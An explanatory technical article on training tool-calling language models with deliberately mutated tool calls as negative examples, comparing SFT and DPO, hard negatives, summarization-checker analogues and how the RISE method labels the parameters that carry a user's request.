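# Training tool-using models on mutated tool calls as negative examples

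## Tool calls, user intent and negative examples

Training on mutated tool calls is a way to teach language models to carry out requests more exactly. Many models now work with *tools*, which are external functions such as a hotel search or a calendar. To use one, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured message that names the tool and gives values for its parameters. A call can be well formed and run without errors but still do something other than what the user asked. To make this rarer, a developer takes a correct call, deliberately makes part of it wrong, and trains the model to prefer the original to the altered copy.

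Researchers disagree about how much mutated tool calls help. In *Emerging from Ground*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that models follow requests much more faithfully after training with RISE, a procedure that includes such calls. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tested several ways of training on wrong actions and found no benefit over the same amount of extra training on correct ones.

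### From request to executed call

A model can only use a tool sensibly if its input describes the tool. The description, or *tool schema*, gives the tool's name, its purpose, and its parameters with their types. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a standard through which servers offer tools to language models, lays down these same elements and puts the parameters in JSON Schema, a notation for stating which fields a message must contain and what kind of value each may hold. A hotel search might have the following schema, in simplified form:

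```
name:         search_hotels
description:  Search for hotels with free rooms on a given night
parameters:   city  (text, required)
              date  (text, YYYY-MM-DD, required)
              sort  (one of: price_asc, price_desc, rating)
              page  (whole number)
```

The model receives all this as text. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the company's software inserts the definitions into the system message, the instructions that precede the conversation, where they take up space like any other input. The model has to guess whatever the schema omits. The first models Kovalenko and Redchych trained received names, descriptions and parameters, but no field showing whether an action could be undone.

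Suppose that in December 2026 a user writes "Find the cheapest hotels in Oslo for 19 January". The correct call is:

`search_hotels(city="Oslo", date="2027-01-19", sort="price_asc", page=1)`

Three of the four values carry the request. "Oslo" passes straight through, "19 January" acquires a year, and "cheapest" turns into an instruction to sort by rising price. The page number is only the usual place to start. Xiong and colleagues give the name *critical parameters* to those whose values come from the user's request, which here means the city, the date and the sort order. (The notation above is shorthand. Qwen models, for instance, write their calls as JSON between a pair of markers that show a program where the call begins and ends.)

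The model writes a tool call, and the application runs it. OpenAI's guide describes a loop of five steps: the application sends the model a request along with the available tools, receives a tool call, executes its own code with the arguments in that call, sends the output back, and receives either a final answer or more calls. In the hotel example, an ordinary program reads the tool name and the four values from the call, without using the user's sentence. It then queries the hotel service and returns a list of hotels, which the model uses to write its reply.

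### Calls that fail and calls that deviate

If the model leaves off the closing bracket, the program cannot parse the call (work out which tool and values the text contains) and stops with an error.

Other calls parse but break the schema. A call with `sort="cheapest"` uses a value outside the three permitted options, and a call with no `city` omits a required parameter. A program can catch both mistakes by checking the call against the schema, and developers can prevent most such mistakes in advance. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a feature that keeps a model from omitting required fields or inventing options, and strict mode in OpenAI's function calling applies this feature to tool calls.

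Changing only the date to `date="2027-01-20"` produces a call that still parses, satisfies the schema and runs, but the hotel service returns an accurate list for the wrong night. Xiong and colleagues call this *intent deviation*, where an agent (a model that acts through tools) appears to function but its actions depart from what the user wanted. Their examples include a date that is one day off and a news search through Baidu when the user expected Bing, so the deviation can lie in the choice of tool as well as in the arguments.

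The server returns no error message because it receives only the tool name and arguments, so it cannot check them against what the user wrote. The Model Context Protocol does provide for errors that go beyond the schema. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a proposal for the protocol, describes a flight-booking tool that accepts only future dates. A JSON schema can express the date's format but not that rule, so the tool's own code rejects other dates with a message that gives the current date, and the model can then correct the call and try again. 20 January 2027 passes every check of this kind because it is a real future date, and another user might want that night. A stricter schema would not help, since any rule against the 20th would block it for everyone.

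Without an error message, the mistake is also easier to overlook afterwards. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports an experiment with faulty tools rather than faulty calls, but its results may apply here too. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also raised a false alarm in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded. The mistake in the hotel case is arguably even harder to notice, because the tool returns correct results for the wrong query. A careful model or user might catch it if the list of hotels shows the date.

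Wrong parameter values are a large share of the errors in models' tool calls. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,500 incorrect calls that 25 models made in response to requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of whether models produce the right calls or rightly make none. Of these, 650 had a wrong parameter value and 403 had a wrong function name. Only 124, or about 8%, had errors that a parser or a strict schema check would clearly catch. These were bad output formats (15 calls), missing required parameters, wrong types and unexpected parameters. Some of the wrong values may also have broken the schema, and the figures describe the mix of errors, not how often models err. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) sorted BFCL errors in much the same way and also identified plausible but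 wrong values, along with unnecessary calls, as the errors that conventional methods have trouble detecting.

### Training on correct and wrong calls

A model writes a call one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is further training that raises the probability of given correct outputs. It needs examples that show what a good response looks like (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Fine-tuning on the hotel request and its correct call, with no wrong calls in the training data, makes the model more likely to write "19" for the day.

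A *preference pair* consists of one context and two continuations, one marked better and one marked worse. For the hotel request, the context is the schema and the user's sentence, the better continuation is the call for 19 January, and the worse one is the call for 20 January. The worse continuation is a *negative example*, an output that the model is trained to avoid. Kovalenko and Redchych also label each pair with the class of mistake in the worse continuation, so that they can train on some classes and leave out others.

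Several training methods can use such pairs. The best known here is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which widens the gap in probability between the better and the worse continuation, relative to a frozen reference model. Türkoğlu notes that DPO can train on a fixed collection of pairs, without a separate model to score answers or new answers generated during training. This is convenient for tool calls because running a live tool for every attempt would be slow.

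In practice, training on the negatives comes after SFT. RISE first fine-tunes a model on correct sequences of calls and then applies DPO to the pairs, on the grounds that a model trained only on correct examples may still produce valid calls that depart from the request. Because the second stage also gives the model more training, a before-and-after comparison is hard to interpret. The fair comparison is with a *control run*, a model given the same amount of extra training on correct calls without the negatives.

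Wrong calls for the pairs can come from models' own failures, as in the collection by Agarwal and colleagues, or from deliberate editing. A *mutated call* is a correct call in which someone has made one or more fields wrong on purpose. The hotel call allows for several, if a tool for hostels is also on offer:

| Changed field | Correct value | Mutated value | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
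| date | 2027-01-19 | 2027-01-20 | Hotels for the following night |
| sort | price_asc | price_desc | The most expensive hotels first |
| city | Oslo | Bergen | Hotels in another city |
| tool | search_hotels | search_hostels | The wrong kind of lodging |

The change of sort order follows a mutation that Xiong and colleagues list, from "cheapest" to "most expensive".

The mutation changes the call's tool or its arguments. The request and the schema normally have to stay the same, because a call is right or wrong only in relation to them. If the developer renamed the parameter `date` to `check_in`, for example, the original call would become the faulty one. Researchers alter schemas for other purposes. In one of their training recipes, Kovalenko and Redchych renamed tools in a third of the examples from their simulated office to keep the model from tying a habit to a particular name. This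 produces more correct examples but no negatives. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *INTENTEST*, rephrase the user's request without changing its meaning and check whether the agent's calls go wrong. They use this method for testing and do not train on the results.

Some mutated calls break the tool's schema without deviating from the user's intent. For example, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, make some of their negatives by deleting required parameters, and Kovalenko and Redchych make some by changing an argument's type. A model that improves after training on such negatives may have learned to follow the format without learning more about what users want.

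### Three meanings of "reject"

The claim that a model has learned to reject deviating calls can refer to any of three abilities, each of which needs separate evidence.

The model may have become less likely to produce such calls. This is what the user of the hotel search needs, and the direct test is to give the model new requests, let it write its calls freely, and count how many deviate. Measuring how well it ranks the two halves of a training pair is a poor substitute. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes a case outside tool use, in which developers applied DPO to make the model refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, the model came to separate preferred from rejected answers almost perfectly on the training measure, but the answers it generated freely did not change. The training measure compares two finished texts, whereas behaviour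 depends on which token the model picks first when it writes its own. The developers attribute the failure to a small dataset and a strong prior tendency to comply, so it may not recur with tool calls, but a high ranking score alone cannot rule it out.

Rejection can also mean that the model makes no call and instead declines the request or asks the user a question. That is the right response if the user forgets to name a date, or if the only available tool reports the weather. Feng and colleagues describe a smart-lock agent whose user asked for recurring weekly access for a guest. The tool had no such option, and the agent granted permanent access when it should have refused or warned the user. By contrast, the request for hotels on 19 January has a correct call, so a model that declined it would avoid the wrong date but still fail the user.

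A model can be good at making correct tool calls but poor at recognizing when to make none, or the reverse. Ross and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.3% on BFCL's test of correct calls but only 36.5% on *irrelevance detection*, which measures how often a model makes no call when none of the offered tools fits the request. The much smaller xLAM 7B scored 58.3% and 79.8%. Training can also raise one score while lowering the other. When Ross and colleagues added examples of declining and asking questions to the fine-tuning data of a 4-billion-parameter model, irrelevance detection rose from 41.1% to 67.5%, while accuracy on calls fell from 57.9% to 51.7%. In a test with spoken requests, *From Text to Voice* (2026) found that Qwen3-Omni recognized 92.7% of the cases that needed a call and 43.9% of those that did not.

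The remaining ability is judging a call that already exists. The judge may be a separate model. Agarwal and colleagues train reward models, which assign a score to a finished call, and count a judgement as correct when the right call scores higher than the wrong one. The judge may also be a probe, a simple classifier attached to the model that wrote the call. Yeats and colleagues trained probes on the internal activations of tool-calling models at the last token of each call. In most layers of most of the models, a randomly chosen wrong call received a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one more than 80% of the time. The models had written these wrong calls themselves, even though their activations often carried some information about the error.

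A good reward model can still improve the tool calls a user receives, without any change to the model that writes them. When Agarwal and colleagues used their reward models to choose the best of several candidate calls, average performance across their benchmarks rose by up to 25%.

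## Why nearly correct calls might teach what correct calls do not

The argument for training on mutated calls has four premises:

1. A correct call leaves open which of the calls close to it are wrong.
2. A pair of calls that differ in one field concentrates training on that field.
3. Calls that really deviate from a user's intent are rare, and labelling them is expensive.
4. Mutated calls are cheap, and a developer can choose which errors they contain.

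If all four hold, mutated calls should make a model more exact than the same effort spent on further correct calls. Xiong and colleagues argue roughly this way for RISE. They say that collecting deviations from a running agent takes a lot of work, because people must write varied requests and study each sequence of calls to work out what the agent should have done. Datasets in which a language model imitates the tools take less work, but they focus on whether the task gets done and lack examples of deviation. RISE therefore makes its own, and requires each mutated value to keep the data type and part of speech of the original so that a parser cannot easily catch it.

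### What a correct call already teaches

Fine-tuning on correct calls does lower the probability of wrong ones. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so raising the probability of "19" lowers the combined probability of the other tokens by the same amount.

SFT minimizes −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct token. Differentiating this with respect to the scores from which the model computes its probabilities gives a simple rule. A training step pushes the correct token's score up in proportion to 1 − *p*, and pushes each wrong token's score down in proportion to that token's own probability. Suppose the model has written the hotel call as far as `date="2027-01-` and treats the day as a single token, with the invented probabilities below:

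| Day | Probability | Push on the score from the correct call | Push from preferring 19 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.70 | +0.30 | +*c* |
| 20 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −*c* |
| 18 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0 |
| All others | 0.04 | −0.04 in total | 0 |

The last column applies to DPO and similar methods, which compare the log-probabilities of the two calls. Everything the calls share up to the date cancels out of the comparison, and so do the scores of the other days. The size of *c* depends on the method's settings, and the table leaves out small effects from the text after the date.

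SFT therefore pushes down hardest on the probability of the wrong day this model is most likely to write, without anyone having to guess which day that is. The pair of correct and mutated calls pushes down the probability of 20 however likely the model is to write it, and does little about the model's usual mistake if that is the 18th.

An explicit negative can still add information that the correct call lacks, because a request often has several acceptable calls. The hotel service may treat `city="Oslo, Norway"` exactly like `city="Oslo"`. SFT lowers the probability of both "Bergen" and the harmless variant, since it counts every token other than the one in the example as wrong. A pair with "Oslo" as the correct value and "Bergen" as the negative penalizes only "Bergen".

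DPO also keeps pushing against the wrong call after SFT has nearly stopped. When the correct token reaches a probability of 0.99, the wrong tokens share only 0.01, so SFT has little left to push down. DPO measures the gap between the two calls relative to the frozen reference model, so its push starts at the same strength however strongly the model already prefers the right date. This could make the preference more robust on unfamiliar requests, or it could waste training on a distinction the model had already learned.

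Arithmetic on one example cannot settle the question, because every update also changes how the model handles other requests. Experiments so far suggest that the negatives add little at most. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, SFT on correct calls alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on critical parameters from 32.38% to 60.02%, and the DPO stage then raised it to 62.19%. For the other four models, the DPO stage added between 1.3 and 2.4 points. Unlike Xiong and colleagues, Kovalenko and Redchych included control runs, and they found no benefit from wrong actions.

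### Small errors in software testing and retrieval

In *mutation testing*, which dates from the 1970s, a tester changes one detail of a working program, such as `<` to `<=`, and runs the program's tests again. If they all still pass, the tests have a gap. The method assumes that real mistakes are mostly small departures from a correct program, and that tests that catch the artificial faults will catch the real ones too. Training on mutated calls needs a similar assumption, but a badly chosen mutant does more harm there because it changes the model instead of just wasting a test run.

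The practice of training on near misses comes from *contrastive learning*, in which a model learns to give matching items a high similarity and other items a low one. A *hard negative* is a wrong example close enough to the right one that the model must learn the relevant feature to tell them apart. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MagicSelector*, use hard negatives to train a retriever, a model that searches a large library for the tools a request may need before the calling model sees any of them. (They apply the same method to a second model that reorders the results.)

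Their retriever's loss function makes it clear why random negatives teach little. Let *s*⁺ be the similarity between the request and the correct tool, *s*ᵢ⁻ the similarity between the request and wrong tool *i*, and τ a constant that sets how sharply differences count. Training pushes each wrong tool away in proportion to its share:

```
share of wrong tool i = exp(sᵢ⁻/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ⁻/τ) )
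```

In an example with a temperature of τ = 0.05, the correct hotel search has a similarity of 0.80. If the only wrong tool is a hostel search with a similarity of 0.75, it gets 27% of the softmax probability. If the only wrong tool is a weather report with a similarity of 0.20, it gets about six millionths, and the retriever learns almost nothing from the example.

Chen and colleagues still begin with random wrong tools, to teach the model basic relevance. The trained model then scores candidate tools for every training request. They remove the correct tools from the ranking, retrain with the highest-scoring remaining tools as the new negatives, and can repeat the cycle. Unlike a fixed set of mutations, these negatives change as the model's confusions change. However, the procedure removes only the tools listed as correct, so if the library holds another tool that would do the job equally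 well, that tool will probably score high and become a negative.

On ToolBench, a benchmark with more than 16,000 web services, the retriever trained with hard negatives ranked a correct tool first for 83.1% of requests on average, compared with 21.2% for the model it was trained from. That gain includes the effect of ordinary training. The results include no run with only random negatives, so the contribution of the hard negatives is unknown.

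### Edited errors and real errors

Some years before the work on tool calls, summarization researchers faced the question of whether errors made by editing correct text prepare a model for real ones. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained FactCC, a checker that judges whether a summary agrees with its source. They took sentences from the source documents and used rules to make some of them wrong. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), these rules negated the sentence or swapped a name, number or pronoun for another.

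Training on invented errors carried over to real ones to some extent. On summaries written by models, FactCC reached 72.88% accuracy, weighted so that guessing gives 50%. That was about 20% above a baseline trained on general data about whether one sentence follows from another.

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained three kinds of checker on FactCC-style edits. The checkers scored over 90% on new edited examples, but between 72% and 77% on real summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. On XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that heavily reword the text, they scored between 51% and 54%, hardly better than guessing.

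Goyal and Durrett sorted the errors by hand to find the cause. On XSum, 60% of a leading summarization model's errors added content that wasn't in the article. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, most errors occurred when a model compressed or merged sentences and got the events wrong. The rules mostly altered names and noun phrases, and produced mistakes about events almost only by swapping pronouns.

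Training on real errors did not reliably carry over to other datasets either. With 2,000 human-labelled XSum examples, the best checker reached 78.7% on XSum, but no checker trained this way got above 55.9% on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Whether the training errors resemble those of the model being checked seems to matter more than whether they came from a program or from human labels.

The XSum experiment also gives some support to the idea that a difference in one field concentrates learning. The checker that reached 78.7% was trained on data that marked which words were wrong. The same design reached only 70.9% when each summary had a single right-or-wrong label. A developer who mutates a call knows which field changed, so the error can be marked without extra labeling. However, these checkers judge finished text, and a model that writes calls may benefit less.

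The mismatch could be milder for tool calls than for summaries. Most of the real errors that Agarwal and colleagues collected for FC-RewardBench, their benchmark for judges of tool calls, were in a parameter value or the function name, the same fields that mutations change. But a mutation can be in the same field as a real error without resembling it. Suppose a model regularly takes "next Friday" to mean this Friday. Replacing the correct date with a random one would rarely reproduce that mistake, so the model would mostly practice rejecting dates it would not have written anyway.

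### Traces of editing

A model might also learn to tell the two calls in a pair apart without comparing either with the request. One of RISE's mutations replaces a value with something unrelated, such as "smartphone" with "banana". If "banana" occurs only in mutated calls, the model can reduce the training loss by making "banana" less likely everywhere, whatever the user wrote. The editing model might also leave subtler traces, such as using round numbers more often or writing city names in a different style. RISE requires a mutated value to keep its data type and part of speech, which removes the crudest traces but still allows "banana" to replace "smartphone", since both are strings and nouns.

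A developer can test for this by training a classifier on the pairs with the request hidden. If the classifier picks the original call much more than half the time on new pairs, the original can be identified from the calls alone.

One remedy is to make every value correct in some pairs and wrong in others. In one pair the user asks for 19 January, and the call for the 19th is better than the call for the 20th. In another the user asks for 20 January, and the order is reversed. The model can't tell which call is better from the calls alone, so it has to use the request to get both pairs right.

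Another remedy is to make harmless edits to some of the correct examples. FactCC's training data included sentences translated into another language and back, which changed the wording but was meant to keep the meaning. The checker then could not treat every sign of alteration as an error. Similarly, some of the preferred tool calls could use "Oslo, Norway", provided the hotel service accepts it.

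Goyal and Durrett measured a drop in accuracy from over 90% on edits to near chance on XSum, as one would expect if their checkers had learned traces of editing. They attribute the drop to the different kinds of error instead, and their count by hand supports them. Both causes may have contributed, since either could produce such a drop.

### Learning from a model's own failures

The obvious way to get realistic errors is to let a model make them, but Xiong and colleagues consider this too expensive, and failures become scarcer as models improve. In *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023), five summarization models of different sizes summarized the same news articles. A much larger model labelled 68% of the summaries from the smallest of the five as inconsistent with the article, but only 14% of those from the largest of the five.

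Collecting a model's own wrong calls takes less labelling than it might appear, at least for tool calls. RISE already has a correct call for every request in its training data, so it could have let the model answer those requests and kept the answers that differed from the reference. It would have had to filter out harmless variants, but nobody would have needed to work out the right call from scratch. Mutation has a clearer advantage for seriously harmful errors that are too rare to collect.

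A model can also learn more from failures than what to avoid. In *NAT*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 solve mathematics problems with a calculator tool and sorted its attempts by whether the final answer was right. They then added an instruction to each problem, asking for a correct solution if the attempt had succeeded and an incorrect one if it had failed. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-Chat 7B on both kinds of attempt and tested it with only the instruction to solve the problem correctly. This method trains the model to imitate failures under a separate instruction, whereas DPO pushes their probability down.

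The source of the failures made a large difference. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests:

| Training data | 2,000 successes | 5,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 55.90% | 64.17% |
| Plus 10,000 failures from GPT-3.5 | 64.64% | 67.42% |
| Plus 10,000 failures from a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B | 52.74% | 57.97% |

The failures that hurt came from a model of the same family and size as the one being trained, so they were probably closer to its own mistakes. Those that helped came from a stronger model, and may have helped because they contained a lot of sound reasoning. Another experiment is consistent with this. When Wang and colleagues added the GPT-3.5 failures without marking them as wrong, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 35.63% to 44.43%. Marking them as failures raised it to 46.93%. Most of the benefit therefore came from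 having more worked attempts to learn from, and only a small part from labeling them as failures.

The tool calls themselves got worse when failures were added to the training data. The model made incorrect calls 3.58% of the time after training on successes alone, 10.47% with unmarked failures added and 7.90% with marked ones. This suggests that training on failures may not make calls more exact. NAT's gains in accuracy also may not carry over to mutated calls, which contain no new reasoning for the model to learn from.

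*From Failure to Mastery* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses failures to decide which correct examples to make. Its procedure, HardGen, first tests two small models on a difficult request for each of 2,095 tools. Both models failed on 1,204 of the tools, and HardGen uses these to build longer tasks, with requests that leave the intermediate steps unstated. A larger model then attempts each task. If one of its calls differs from the correct one, a second agent gives it a hint, and it has up to three attempts per call. HardGen keeps a sequence only if every call in it ends up correct, which yielded 27,000 sequences and no negative examples.

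Fine-tuning on these sequences raised Qwen3-4B's overall score on version 3 of BFCL from 62.13% to 73.70%. Reinforcement learning on the same data, in which the model makes its own attempts and receives a reward for good ones, reached 79.14%. When the difficult requests were left out of training, the score on multi-turn conversations was 54.38% instead of 63.13%. Hao and colleagues do not report a version with randomly chosen tools, so it is unclear how much the record of failures contributed. Even so, HardGen weakens the case for negatives, because a developer who knows where a model goes wrong can also train it on correct calls for just those situations.

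None of these tool-use studies trains one model on mutated calls and another on its own wrong calls with everything else equal. Gekhman and colleagues came closer in summarization. They trained the same 11-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples from each of several sources, half of them consistent with the article, and took all the articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The scores below are out of 100, and 50 is chance:

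| Source of the inconsistent summaries | Articles from CNN and the Daily Mail | Articles from XSum |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC: edits by rule | 81.2 | 65.1 |
| DocNLI: replaced words and names | 81.7 | 81.1 |
| Falsesum: phrases rewritten by a trained model | 87.2 | 69.7 |
| TrueTeacher: errors that summarization models made | 86.2 | 85.7 |

On familiar articles, training on edited errors worked as well as training on real ones, and Falsesum scored slightly higher. On XSum, real errors worked better, by a wide margin over FactCC and Falsesum but by less than five points over DocNLI, so how the errors are edited matters a great deal. A model trained on neither, but on a general dataset about whether one text follows from another, scored 81.1 on familiar articles and 85.0 on XSum. Adding FactCC's edits to that dataset raised the score on familiar articles by 3.1 points and lowered the XSum score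 by 3.7.

Two differences in the training data could each account for part of TrueTeacher's lead, though. The models that generated its summaries had learned to summarize from XSum, so their output probably resembled the XSum test summaries in style. Its labels also came from a model with 540 billion parameters, whereas the labels for the edits followed from the editing procedure.

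## Obtaining correct calls and marking the fields that carry the request

Suppose a dataset matches a request for hotels on 19 January with a call for 20 January. If a mutation changes the date to the 21st, the original and mutated calls are both wrong. If it happens to change the date to the 19th, the pair trains the model to prefer the wrong night to the right one. Mutation doesn't correct the original call, and one wrong call can produce many bad pairs.

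Reference calls sometimes contain wrong functions or wrong parameter values. *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes a system that chooses a model for each tool-calling request, reports both kinds of error in ConFETTI, a set of 506 conversation entries used for testing. GPT-5 flagged suspect entries, and the researchers then reviewed each suggestion.

*LoopTool* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) measured how such errors affect training. Its procedure compares a model's calls with the reference calls and uses a second model to judge which is right where they differ. If the reference is wrong, the first model's call replaces it. The procedure then writes new examples based on the difficult cases. Without the check, accuracy on BFCL was 71.30% instead of 73.00% after the second round of training, and 72.61% instead of 74.34% after the third. Zhang and colleagues think wrong labels spread into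 the new examples. Those were positive examples rather than negatives, but mutation would multiply a wrong label in the same way.

### From working calls to requests

RISE starts with tools and writes the user's request last. Xiong and colleagues took their tools from MCP.so, a directory of more than 17,000 Model Context Protocol servers. They sampled the 1,000 most popular servers across subject areas, filtered them for documentation, accessibility and community recognition, and removed near-duplicates. This left 100 servers with 728 tools.

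GPT-4o then wrote candidate calls from the tools' schemas, some with only the required parameters and others with every parameter. RISE sent each call to the real server and discarded those that had invalid parameters, returned an error message or timed out.

Next, GPT-4o arranged the remaining calls into *trajectories*, sequences of calls that together carry out a larger task. The calls can run one after another, run in parallel or depend on an earlier result. From each trajectory, GPT-4o wrote a request that would justify every call in it. Users rarely know technical values such as "ID 123", so RISE replaced these with phrases like "that order". GPT-4o then checked that each request matched its trajectory, and RISE kept the examples that passed.

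Writing the call before the request saves labour, since someone who starts from a call for 19 January only needs to write a sentence that asks for it. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, also generate the call first, because they found that the request and the call match better in this order.

The drawback is that the calls contain whatever values a language model tends to write. In ToolACE, a public dataset of synthetic calls, Greenstein and colleagues found that the values of a currency parameter were overwhelmingly US dollars. They built a dataset with more varied values and wording. Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.2% on part of BFCL after training on this dataset, compared with 77.8% after training on a ToolACE sample of the same size. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the values from that of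 the wording. Still, starting from a narrow set of calls will probably limit the variety of mutations.

### What running a call does not verify

A successful run shows only that the server accepted the call. The call for 20 January would also run successfully, and so might a search for hotels in a city that doesn't exist, if the service returns an empty list. RISE can't use the run to compare the call with the user's request, because RISE generates the request later.

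The agreement between call and request therefore depends on GPT-4o, which wrote both and then checked them. If it gets a parameter's meaning wrong when writing the request, it may well repeat the error when checking. A check by a person or a different model would be more independent.

The links between calls are also less certain to be correct than the calls themselves. Xiong and colleagues describe running each call separately before GPT-4o arranges the calls into trajectories, but they don't describe running the finished trajectories. A trajectory could therefore include a search for orders followed by a call that opens order 123, even though the real search never returned that order.

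### Critical parameters and critical tools

Once it has a correct trajectory, RISE needs to know which fields a mutation should change. Its definition starts from the *key elements* of the request. Each key element *K*ⱼ consists of something the user wants and the value that specifies it, and it corresponds to one tool call *t*ⱼ. If *P*(*t*ⱼ) is the set of parameters in that call, then:

```
ICPⱼ  = { p in P(tⱼ) : the value of p comes from the value of Kⱼ }
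T_ICT = { tⱼ in the trajectory : ICPⱼ is not empty }
```

The first line defines the call's critical parameters (ICP stands for "intent-aware critical parameter"). The second defines the *critical tools* as those with at least one critical parameter.

Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with the request "Get 1 micro brewery in Denver, CO and recommend 3 same-type breweries." Four parameters are critical:

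| Parameter | Value | Words in the request |
|---|---|---|
| by_type | micro | "micro brewery" |
| by_city | Denver | "Denver" |
| by_state | CO | "CO" |
| size | 3 | "3 same-type breweries" |

These parameters make `brewery/search` and `brewery/random` critical tools. The trajectory also uses `brewery/by_id`, which looks up a brewery by its identifier. That identifier comes from another call, not the user, so neither the parameter nor the tool is critical.

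In the hotel search, the user supplies the day and month of the date, while the year comes from the calendar. The definition applies to whole parameters, so it marks the entire date.

To apply the definition, RISE takes a language model through four steps:

1. Find the constraints that the request states or implies.
2. Collect every parameter value in the correct trajectory.
3. Check whether each value matches one of the constraints in meaning.
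4. Remove parameters that have no direct evidence in the request.

Xiong and colleagues don't report how often this labelling is correct. The closest figure is GPT-4o's score for how well the critical values match the requests, which was 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.77 for the older dataset ToolBench. This score would not show whether the labelling had missed a critical parameter, and RISE never mutates the ones it misses. If RISE mistakenly marks a harmless parameter as critical, it may train the model to avoid an acceptable call.

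### Where a value comes from

"Comes from" is easy to apply to "Denver" and harder to apply to a value that never appears in the request. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, sort the values in tool calls by their source. They did this to study models that judge calls, but the categories also show where RISE's definition becomes difficult:

| Source of the value | Hotel example | Critical under RISE's definition? |
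|---|---|---|
| Text the judge can see | city="Oslo" | Yes, if the user wrote the text |
| Text in another format | "19 January" as 2027-01-19 | Yes |
| A default in the schema | page=1, if the schema gives it as the default | No |
| An earlier result missing from the judge's input | The ID of a hotel found by a search | No |
| No matching text | "cheapest" as price_asc | Yes, if the labelling model makes the inference |

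The first and last steps of the labelling conflict over implied constraints. The first step includes constraints that the request only implies, but the last removes parameters without direct evidence. If a user wants a room "for my wife and me", `guests=2` follows from the request, but the number 2 isn't in it, so a strict labelling model might drop the parameter.

Ma and colleagues' results suggest that models tend to be strict in this way. They tested seven judges, setting each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct values overall. On one benchmark, the judges accepted correct values without matching text 23 to 32 percentage points less often than correct values with it. Some caution was reasonable there, since only 45% of the values without matching text were correct, compared with 97.5% of those with it.

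On another benchmark, the judges accepted correct default values 14 to 51 points less often than correct visible ones, even though the schema in their input stated the defaults. Default and visible values were correct about equally often (77% and 75%). RISE's labelling model has a different task, which is to decide where a value comes from, assuming the value is right. But a tendency to look for matching text could affect both tasks.

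RISE's definition of a critical parameter leaves defaults unmarked, even when changing one would make the call wrong. The hotel request doesn't mention a page, so `page=1` isn't critical, but `page=2` would skip the cheapest hotels, which the user wants. If RISE mutates only critical parameters, it will never produce this error as a negative.

A larger gap is that the definition excludes values carried from one call to the next. Suppose the user asks the agent to book the cheapest hotel, and the search returns a list with an ID for each hotel. The booking call must contain the right ID, or the agent will book the wrong hotel. The definition excludes this ID because the user never states it, even though "cheapest" determines which ID is right. RISE makes its requests more realistic by replacing "ID 123" with "that order", but this also removes the ID from the text that its labelling relies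 on.

Such errors are common in at least some kinds of work. In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied calls to real cloud-networking services, where many values come from earlier results. They describe picking the wrong field, or the wrong item in a list, as a frequent failure. In a preliminary audit of seven leading models, only 2.1% of the failed calls broke the schema, while the rest had the right form but wrong values.

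Finally, one value can have several written forms. Kovalenko and Redchych found BFCL prompts in which the user wrote "Chi-town" and the benchmark expected "Chicago, IL". The parameter is clearly critical, since the city comes from the user, but a simple text search wouldn't match the two forms. The grading rules of *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, count a value as grounded if it follows from the user's words by an unambiguous standard mapping, such as "Chicago O'Hare" to "ORD". The rules also accept values from earlier tool results and simple arithmetic, so they cover more than RISE's definition.

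Datasets also differ in which form counts as correct. According to *UniToolCall* (2026), the benchmark ACEBench converts "tomorrow" to an absolute date, while HammerBench leaves it unchanged. A developer who mixes data from both would need to settle on one convention before making mutations. Otherwise, a call labeled correct in one dataset could look like an error in the other.

Ma and colleagues' method for helping judges might also improve the labelling. A separate model reads the whole history without seeing the proposed call, then writes down each argument's expected value and where that value comes from. On a benchmark with long tool results, their largest judge scored a correct value above a wrong one in 95.1% of pairs with this method, up from 78.9% without it. When the separate model could see the proposed call, it named a wrong proposed value as the expected one up to six times as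 often. RISE's labelling and consistency check both use the finished call, so they may be open to the same bias.

### Errors defined by a tool's effects

EffectWorld, the simulated environment that Kovalenko and Redchych built for their experiments, defines some errors without asking where a value came from. Each tool declares what it does to the world:

| Effect | What the tool does | Example | Rule for the agent |
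|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Do not call it for a value already known |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | Find events | Do not repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that can be corrected | Move an event | Read the current data first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that cannot be undone | Delete an event, send an email | Propose the action and wait for confirmation |

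Sending an email counts as destructive because nobody can make the recipients unread it.

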